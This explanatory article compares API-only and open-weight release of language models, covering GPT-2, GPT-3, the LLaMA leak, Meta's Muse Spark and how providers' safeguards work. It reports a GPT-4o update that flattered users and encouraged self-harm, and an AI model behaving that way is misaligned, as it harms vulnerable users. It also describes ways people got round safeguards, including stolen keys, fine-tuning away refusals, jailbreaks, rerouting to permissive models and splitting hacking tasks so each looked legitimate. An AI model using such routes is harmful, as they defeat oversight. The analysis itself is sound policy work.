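# API-only access or open weights: how powerful language models are released, and what each choice costs

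## What is the difference between offering a model through an API and releasing its weights?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review published by the British science ministry. The developer then has to choose how other people can use the model. It can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for one program to make requests of another. Or it can publish the model as a file for anyone to download. Such a model is usually called "open-weight" because the file consists almost entirely of numbers called weights. A model whose weights stay private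 is called "closed".

Strong models of both kinds are in use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model in the comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November. The best American one was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December.

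A developer can also do both with one model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation page for an earlier model in the Kimi family, offers both downloadable weights and an API. Since a model with open weights can also have an API, the distinction depends on whether anyone outside the company has the weights.

### What weights are, and what running a model involves

Training starts with more or less arbitrary numbers and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text, to improve the model's predictions. The weights are the numbers at the end of training. The model's abilities are spread across these numbers, and the file contains no list of facts or rules that a person could look up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up roughly 1.5 terabytes at a little over half a byte each.

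To run the model, software loads the weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. It splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, then does a long series of calculations with the weights to get a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, but the next token may require different ones, so all the weights have to be available.

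None of this changes the weights. Changing them requires fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples so that its behaviour moves towards them. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. A light version can adapt a general model to a specialised task within hours on one high-end GPU, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, an explanatory article from June 2026.

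### One request, two routes

Suppose a programmer suspects a flaw in the login page of a website, pastes in the code, and asks a model to find the hole and show how someone could exploit it. Most people who ask this want to fix the hole, though a burglar would ask the same thing. Through an API, the request travels like this:

1. The programmer has already opened an account and received a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The provider can ask for proof of identity at this point, or turn away customers from certain countries.
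2. The programmer's software sends the code, the question and the key to the provider's servers. From here on the provider can read the request and log it.
3. The server checks the key and the account's recent use. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes a common way of limiting use, the "token bucket": each account has an allowance that refills on a timetable, and requests draw it down. An account with an empty bucket gets no answer.
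4. A classifier, usually a smaller model that sorts text into categories, may scan the request for signs of an attack. The provider can block the request or hand it to a weaker model.
5. The main model runs on the provider's GPUs. It may produce an answer, or it may produce a refusal.
6. Another classifier may scan the output, and the provider can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks the text as machine-made.
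7. The answer goes back and the provider bills the account. Later it can search its logs for patterns across many requests, and close accounts.

A programmer using a model through an API sees only the text that goes in and comes out, and has to trust the provider about everything in between. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can change the model behind an API without notice. It also lists surveillance and leaks among the risks, which matter to a programmer who has just pasted in confidential code with a security flaw.

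With open weights, the programmer first downloads the file, typically from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The host can record the download and ask for agreement to a licence. After that, the programmer can run the model without anyone outside seeing how it is used. The web page that carries Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) also gives commands for starting a server on the user's own machine and sending it a request in the same format that OpenAI's API uses, but to a local address. The two routes are therefore almost identical for the programmer's software. But with open weights, no provider can close the programmer's account or limit the rate of requests, and logs and classifiers run only if the programmer chooses to install them. The model may still refuse requests, but the programmer can fine-tune it until it stops refusing.

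Many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run the model. The host sees their requests and can filter them, but the model's developer doesn't see the requests. A customer who dislikes one host's filters can switch to another host, or buy hardware and run the model themselves.

### Refusal training and system-level safeguards

Refusal training or any of several system-level safeguards could have stopped the login request. Before release, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests by itself. That behaviour is stored in the weights and is copied with them. System-level safeguards are everything the provider runs around the model, such as classifiers, logs, rate limits and account bans, and they stay on the provider's servers.

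Moonshot AI's documentation shows both at work in other companies' models. The company tested several closed models on its own 80-task coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and on 13 others the system switched to a fallback model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten tasks ended in refusals by its "cyber guard", while the older GPT-5.5 refused three. Since none of the tasks were real attacks, most of the blocks were presumably false alarms, which are a drawback of this kind of protection.

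The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. It reports that the model refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three standard tests. Mistral also warns that the download does not include the protections on its API, so anyone who runs the model has to build their own, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) ("Mistral has opened the weights of an AI model with a trillion parameters"). The 96.6% figure applies only to the model as Mistral released it, not to copies that others have since fine-tuned.

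A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and careful users may want them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Removing refusal training takes more work because it means changing the weights. Neither kind of safeguard is dependable alone, even on a provider's own servers. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still succeed about half the time. Providers therefore combine several safeguards, so that a request that gets past one may be stopped by the next. A developer who releases the weights can be sure of delivering only the safeguards trained into them.

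### Five differences

| | API only | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds a copy? | The developer, and any cloud company it works with | Anyone who has downloaded the file |
| Can the developer observe use? | Yes, request by request | Only use of its own API |
| Can users alter the model? | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the provider offers one | Yes, given hardware and skill |
| Can the developer reverse the release? | Yes, by patching or withdrawing the model | No |
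| Who pays for the hardware? | The provider, which charges for use | Whoever runs the model |

The two forms of release differ most sharply in whether the developer can reverse them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back. Hosting sites can delete a file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for casual users, but this does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

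The same power can also harm customers. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in June 2026, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working. A company with downloaded weights can keep running the same version for as long as its hardware lasts.

API access and open weights differ less sharply on alteration than the table suggests, because some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. Solaiman and colleagues note that this can override a model's safety training, even when the customer means no harm. The provider can still inspect the training examples and shut down the altered model, whereas a developer that releases weights may never learn that an altered version exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers of open-weight models cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, and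 that users can remove any labelling the developer built into the weights.

### Open-weight and open-source

Newspapers and companies often call downloadable models "open source", which is usually wrong. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone can read a program's code, change it and share the result. The nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training data and code as well as the weights, but most developers publish only the weights. NVIDIA's listing for Kimi K3, for example, gives the size of the training data and the way Moonshot AI collected it as "undisclosed". Someone who downloads the weights can run and alter Kimi K3, but cannot check whether it was trained on copyrighted books or retrain it from scratch.

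Released weights can also carry licence restrictions. Mistral Large 4 has a modified permissive software licence, and anyone who wants to sell access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Such conditions do not fit the usual meaning of open source, which allows use for any purpose.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Some models are fully open. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with their data and training code, and a public consortium in Switzerland has done the same with a national model. OECD's *AI openness* describes openness as a spectrum, since a developer can open or close the code, documentation,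 data and weights separately.

### The range from fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, devised the best-known version of that spectrum. It sorts generative systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. Most of the original examples are now out of date, so the table gives current ones.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | Unreleased models inside laboratories, rarely named |
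| Gradual or staged | Get more access in steps | Mistral Large 4 |
| Hosted | Use the model in the developer's own app or website | Meta's Muse Spark, at its launch in April 2026 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Downloadable | Run, inspect and alter the weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo |
| Fully open | Also study and reuse the data and code | OLMo |

Staged release fits awkwardly here, because it is a way of moving along the scale more than a place on it. Mistral opened an API preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights 23 days later. In between it finished its security tests, as ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported at the time of the preview. Gating, which means admitting only selected users, is a separate choice again, and a developer can combine it with hosted, API or downloadable access. (A neighbouring idea, "structured access",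 treats controlled use as a policy in its own right.)

The steps also differ greatly in how easily they can be undone. A company that moves from a chat website to an API can reverse that decision the following week. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, which seems right because that is the only step nobody can take back. Weights can also become public before the company plans to release them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, with the weights to follow, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

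### Available is not the same as usable

The main argument of *Beyond Release* is that a model's place on the scale shows what its developer has released, but not whether people can use it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish the availability of a component from access to it, which they say depends on resources, technical usability and utility. Their example for resources is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that needs at least eight data-centre GPUs, which cost about $200,000 without servers. Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at the time. A thousand-token question and a thousand-token answer together cost less than two cents, so the closed model was much more accessible to a student with a question about code.

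Usability depends on how much skill a person needs to use the model. Running a model from its weights requires someone to install, configure and maintain the serving software, whereas a chat website only requires typing. Utility depends on whether the model does what the person needs. For example, the documentation for Llama 3.1 lists eight languages, and Swahili is not one of them.

This also applies to malicious users. Those who could never set up a server can still use a closed model through a good chat interface, but they may be unable to run a huge open-weight model. How hard an open-weight model is to run depends heavily on its size. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also published small models that it had trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model R1, and one with eight billion weights runs on a personal computer.

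## Why did developers start withholding weights?

In the 2010s, researchers who trained a new language model commonly published its weights with the paper so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI departed from this practice when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, publishing a much smaller version and withholding the full model. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, few enough to run on a good personal computer, so the cost of hardware would have prevented almost nobody from using it.

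### GPT-2 and the first staged release

GPT-2 could continue any opening in a matching style for a page or more, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so it claimed only that withholding the weights would limit who could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the problem.

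In May OpenAI turned the delay into a policy, which it called staged release. The smallest version, with 124 million weights, had come out in February. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so the company hoped to learn from each before releasing the next. Four research groups studied the larger versions before their public release. Some signed a legal agreement and received the model, while others generated text through an interface without access to the weights.

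Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported what OpenAI and its partners had learned by November. They had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but nobody doing it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage of the launch, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of it. They acknowledged that monitoring public forums would miss governments and serious criminal groups, which do not make their plans there. They also knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

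GPT-2 could be used to cause harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it on four collections of extremist writing, and it produced text consistent with each ideology. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people would believe fake news written by GPT-2. They gave three versions of the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had each write 20 continuations, and kept the most readable three or four. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger versions' stories credible around 75% of the time, about the same as real articles. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away.

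Picking a model's outputs by hand makes the model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study with an automated process. This time, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion weights made less difference than the previous increase in size. The 774-million version was already public, so this was a reason to think that releasing the 1.5-billion version would add little.

Detection worked moderately well. A simple classifier that looked at words and word pairs distinguished GPT-2's text from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a different language model, as a detector and reached about 95% on the largest version. The detector would be less useful on a real website, where one text in a hundred might be machine-made, compared with half in the test. If it were wrong 5% of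 the time on both kinds of text, humans would have written about five of every six posts it flagged there.

### The case against OpenAI's caution

Many researchers thought OpenAI had overstated the danger, and some accused it of seeking publicity. Their case grew stronger in 2019, when two recent master's graduates rebuilt the model, according to a *Wired* article that appears on beSpacific as *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial*. Their group, at Brown University, published its version partly to show that replication was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy could no longer work, because OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could build the full model themselves.

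Another group of critics argued that withholding a text generator makes it harder for others to detect fake text. Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and found that it was good at recognising its own output. They concluded that researchers should release such generators. OpenAI's detection results count partly against this argument, since a detector built on RoBERTa was better at recognising GPT-2's output than one built on GPT-2 itself.

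The critics were right that others could replicate GPT-2, and withholding it delayed access by nine months at most. Whether that delay prevented any harm is much harder to judge. Propagandists may have left GPT-2 alone because they lacked the best version, or because even the best version was more trouble than writing posts by hand. Nobody had a comparison that could show which explanation was right.

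### GPT-3 and the commercial API

OpenAI concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. But for its next model, GPT-3, it launched an API on 11 June 2020 instead of publishing the weights in stages. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, and the company invited people to apply for access.

In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, whereas small companies could also use an API. Third, OpenAI could not predict what people would do with GPT-3, and an API allowed it to limit misuse by starting with a few users, admitting more over time, and cutting off anyone who caused harm.

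OpenAI used that control from the beginning. Every application built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before launch. OpenAI asked who the users were, how risky the application was and how open-ended it was. A tool that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject worried the company more than one with a narrow purpose or a human checking the output. Developers could lose access for harassment, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). OpenAI also opened a programme for academics, which soon had tens of thousands of applicants for a very small number of places.

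All three reasons led to the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. A company that wants revenue would keep the weights private even if the model were harmless. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 before it had any product to protect, which is some evidence that its worry about misuse was sincere. However, eventually releasing GPT-2 cost it no sales, whereas releasing GPT-3 would have cost it money. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, and such a licence would be worth much less if anyone could download the weights.

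### Shevlane's argument for structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, made a general case for this kind of release. He thought the debate since GPT-2 had been stuck on which information to publish, and he wanted developers to ask instead how people should be able to interact with a model.

A language model is both a file and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share the file, and they can run it on a suitable computer to write an essay or sort social media posts.

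A developer who controls only the file has little power to prevent misuse, because knowledge of how to do something rarely divides into a harmless part and a harmful part. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The file was useless to people who couldn't replace that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot. A developer also can't recall the file or stop recipients from passing it on.

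People can, however, use a model without having its weights. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A developer that keeps the weights can decide who may use the model and for what, and can change the rules as it learns more.

Limits on how people use a model also do little without limits on altering and copying it, because anyone who holds the weights can train the safety features away. Researchers had tried to build such limits into models that run on the user's own machine, for instance by encrypting the weights or by adding extra weights that ruin the model's performance if anybody changes them. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle. When the model runs on the developer's servers, users can't alter it and the developer can enforce its rules, so he considers the cloud the natural place for structured access.

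GPT-2's release does not meet this standard. OpenAI controlled only which version people received, and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

Shevlane saw several drawbacks to structured access. It gives power to developers, who may have a commercial interest in their decisions and may not have to account for them. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power, since each user gains the freedom to use it but no say over what others do with it. Running the servers may be too expensive for university laboratories, so he proposed a shared organisation to host their models. Researchers also need to look inside models. They might send their analysis software to the developer, who would run it and return the results, but he left open how much they could learn without also learning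 how to copy the model.

The argument depends on nobody else publishing an equally capable model, which no single developer can ensure. If somebody does, people whom an API turns away can download that model instead. Shevlane seems right that an API gives more control than a download, but how useful that control is depends on what other models are available.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a compromise, sharing weights only with people it approved. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It wanted researchers without large budgets to be able to study such models, so it offered the weights under a non-commercial licence and decided on applications case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating.

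Shevlane had described this weakness. Solaiman and colleagues had also noted in 2019 that every extra partner made a leak more likely, and the risk grows quickly. Suppose a developer approves a thousand researchers and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. A careless API customer can leak a key, but the provider can cancel it the same day. With a restricted download, vetting determines who gets the weights first but has little influence over who gets them afterwards.

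After this, Meta dropped most of the restrictions instead of moving to an API. From July 2023 anyone who accepted the licence could download Llama 2, and most companies could use it commercially. Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not depend on selling access to its models. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), the Llama family gave Meta influence over the wider industry, while its rivals earned more by selling access.

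### OpenAI and Meta change course

Competition pushed OpenAI back towards open weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, which came close to OpenAI's best. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, gave Fortune a more commercial explanation. He said that value was moving from the models to the systems customers build with them, and that an open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who did not want ChatGPT or the API.

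In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them by fine-tuning. Two days after the release, it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without publishing its weights.

Meta was moving toward closed weights. In the summer of 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*). On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first flagship language model with closed weights. People could use it in Meta's own products, but only selected partners could try the API. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that this made it more closed than the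 paid models of Meta's rivals.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later gave safety as the reason. According to Telecomlive, he told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had raised concerns early in training, particularly about biological risks. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the company rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological attacks because it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would help someone carry one out. Meta lowered the rating by training the model to refuse, detecting persistent malicious use, and monitoring suspicious accounts over long periods. It could not have done the detection and monitoring on downloaded copies, so its case that Muse Spark was safe to offer depended on withholding the weights.

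The same document contains evidence that withholding the weights may have made little difference, because people could already download a model that was nearly as helpful. Meta tested how well models, including three unnamed open-weight ones, could help with the hardest steps in making and using such weapons. The best open-weight model scored 56.3 on the biological tests, against Muse Spark's 50.0. The two tied at 92.0 on the practical side of carrying out an attack, and Muse Spark led on the chemical tests by 66.7 to 53.3.

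Meta also had business reasons to withhold Muse Spark's weights. It had paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Wang's previous company, Scale AI, and developers had responded poorly to Llama 4, Meta's last open model. Kahn describes Muse Spark as primarily an in-house tool at launch.

Meta's closed period was short, ending on 10 August 2026 with the release of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that Meta had trained Glimmer on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models. On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which treats concentrated power as the greater danger. He argues that if only one person had an AI that was superhuman at hacking, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had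 one, they would use it to repair their systems. His argument depends on defenders acting at least as fast as attackers. Zuckerberg also called on the US government to remove obstacles for American open models, which have to compete with Chinese ones, and gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

On 15 October Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company gave the model additional safety training and that the model met its thresholds for release. It does not explain what would replace the monitoring Meta had relied on in April. Three days earlier Meta had unveiled two stronger models, Wonder and Wonder Full, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), and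 it kept both closed.

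## What misuse can a provider stop through an API?

The monitoring that Meta relied on for Muse Spark is one of about a dozen controls a company can use when it offers a model through an API. Some apply before a customer sends anything, others while the model is answering, and others days or weeks later. Much of the evidence on how well they work comes from the providers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including many cases in which one control failed and another worked.

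### Accounts, regions and terms of use

Requiring an account deters people who would misuse a model on a whim, and the provider can close an account that is misused. But an account does not prove that the person sending requests is the customer. An API key works for anyone who has it, and criminals collect keys from phone apps, public code and hacked company networks. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the attacker's requests appear in the provider's records under a paying customer's account, mixed with the customer's own harmless requests.

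Resellers cause a similar problem. Anthropic found that one account was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, none of whom had signed up with the company.

Account controls did better at protecting a model that Anthropic had not released. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a pre-release version of Claude through one of them. The attacker had already stolen working keys from one AI vendor, but a stolen key gives access only to what its owner is allowed to use, and every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed.

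Regional limits keep out companies that follow the rules. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia or China, but a group in Russia that was writing software for attack drones got around this by sending its traffic through rented servers elsewhere. The limit still makes enforcement easier, because the provider only has to establish where a customer is, not what the customer intends. When Anthropic banned a China-based user who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, it cited its regional policy and its ban on weapons work.

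Usage terms deter businesses that worry about breaking a contract, but they will not deter someone who is already committing extortion. They also give the provider grounds to close an account without having to prove a crime.

### Classifiers and refusals

An input classifier can block a request before the main model answers it. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every related exchange. The applicants planned to work at a military research institute on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, and to study changes that could help it spread and evade immunity. The classifier also alerted investigators, who found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it.

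Another grant application, about relatives of the smallpox virus, got past the classifier, and Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, which is useful for making vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The classifier was working properly. A setting strict enough to block this application would also have blocked a good deal of ordinary medical research.

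Other harmful projects contain nothing technical to detect. A purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to help get European goods past export controls, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The individual requests were for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which any purchasing department needs.

The main model can refuse harmful requests even when nobody has built a classifier for that harm. Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware. Anthropic admits its safeguards were less consistent when no single session revealed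 what the work was for.

An output classifier can catch a dangerous reply to a question that looked innocent. It is much less useful when the harm depends on who publishes the text. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Readers were supposed to think the sites were independent local newsrooms, and nothing in an article's text would show that they weren't.

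Skilled attackers can also defeat the safeguards on closed models outright. The nonprofit FAR.AI did this with xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

People whose requests are blocked often switch to another model. The developer of the platform for life scientists added a function that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu stayed with Anthropic but used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models with looser safeguards. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers on its stronger models had limited the quality of the help the researcher got, but had not stopped the research.

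### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Consider a hypothetical provider that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
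|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful. If each takes a person five minutes to review, the provider needs about 105 reviewers working eight hours a day to find 95 harmful requests. The provider could set the classifier to flag fewer requests. If that cut false alarms to 0.01% of harmless requests but reduced the share of harmful requests caught to 70%, reviewers would have about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. But 30 harmful requests a day would get through instead of five.

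The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. If it withholds only the flagged answer, 10,000 mistakes among 10 million requests will annoy some customers, but most will never notice. If it closes the account after every alarm, it could lose thousands of innocent customers a day. So a provider can reasonably block a request because of one flag, but it needs more evidence to ban a customer.

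A provider can get that evidence by looking at everything an account does. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 50,000 accounts that send 200 a day each, and ten of these accounts each send ten harmful requests a day. An innocent account will get one false flag every five days on average. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least five flags in a day, it will almost certainly find all ten bad accounts, and it will investigate an innocent one about once every nine days. Nearly all the accounts it investigates will be bad ones, even though the classifier is no more accurate than before.

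This calculation assumes that false flags fall at random, which is not true of real accounts. A security consultant who studies malicious code all day will trigger the classifier repeatedly, and may collect more flags than a careful criminal. An attacker who spreads requests over many accounts may never reach five flags on any of them. Providers therefore have to look at more than the number of flags.

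Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe how Anthropic does this. They gave each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points were for the user's apparent intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute through the interface in use, and up to 30 for actual or possible damage. The number of different attack techniques a user tried correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). A better sign of high risk was using Claude for "lateral movement", which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that did this scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group.

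The study covered only accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Its results therefore show which banned users looked most dangerous to Anthropic, but not how well the same signals separate criminals from legitimate customers.

### Rate limits and logs

Rate limits restrict how many requests an API key can make, whether its owner or a thief is using it. They work best against misuse that needs many requests, such as mass-produced spam or scanning thousands of websites for weaknesses, and do little against someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen. They are also hard to set for programming agents, which can send long bursts of requests while doing ordinary work.

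Logs let the provider find misuse that it failed to block. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed in mid-September 2025 in Claude Code, its agentic coding tool. Investigators concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to try to hack about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group's staff chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second.

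By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, Claude had searched internal databases and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service. There was also evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude. (Claude's mistakes had slowed the group down somewhat, since it sometimes reported passwords that did not work.)

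Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. These steps came too late to prevent the first break-ins, but the group lost the tool it used for most of its work, and some victims got a warning they might otherwise have received much later or not at all. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for hacking and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

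If the group had used a downloaded model, no provider could have noticed the group or banned it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) draws the same contrast.

Logs also have gaps. Some services offer zero data retention, which means they don't keep requests and answers, and businesses with confidential material have good reasons to want it. The platform for life scientists used such a service to hide what its users were asking. A provider also sees only the part of a project that passes through its own model. One China-based developer of software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network. A provider may see propaganda articles while someone is preparing them, but it has to rely on other people's research to learn what happens after publication.

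Outsiders sometimes notice misuse before the provider does. Anthropic began investigating the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which tracks the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic then used its logs to confirm the tip and see how the operation worked.

### Bans, patches and withdrawal

A ban stops an account at once, but a determined user can open another. In May 2026, Anthropic closed every account it could connect to the platform for life scientists and worked with partners to take down the servers that relayed the platform's traffic. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Repeated bans still slow such users down and cost them money, and each new account gives the provider another chance to identify them.

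A banned user also keeps whatever the model has already produced. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude.

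A provider can also change its safeguards for every customer at once, although this does not undo the misuse that prompted the change. After finding the weapons projects, Anthropic added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) uses such cases to argue that providers need safeguards on their own services. In the paper's tests, Chinese open-weight models were behind the best closed models but still showed what Anthropic considers a worrying ability to identify people and improve weapons. Anthropic's new classifiers have no effect on those models.

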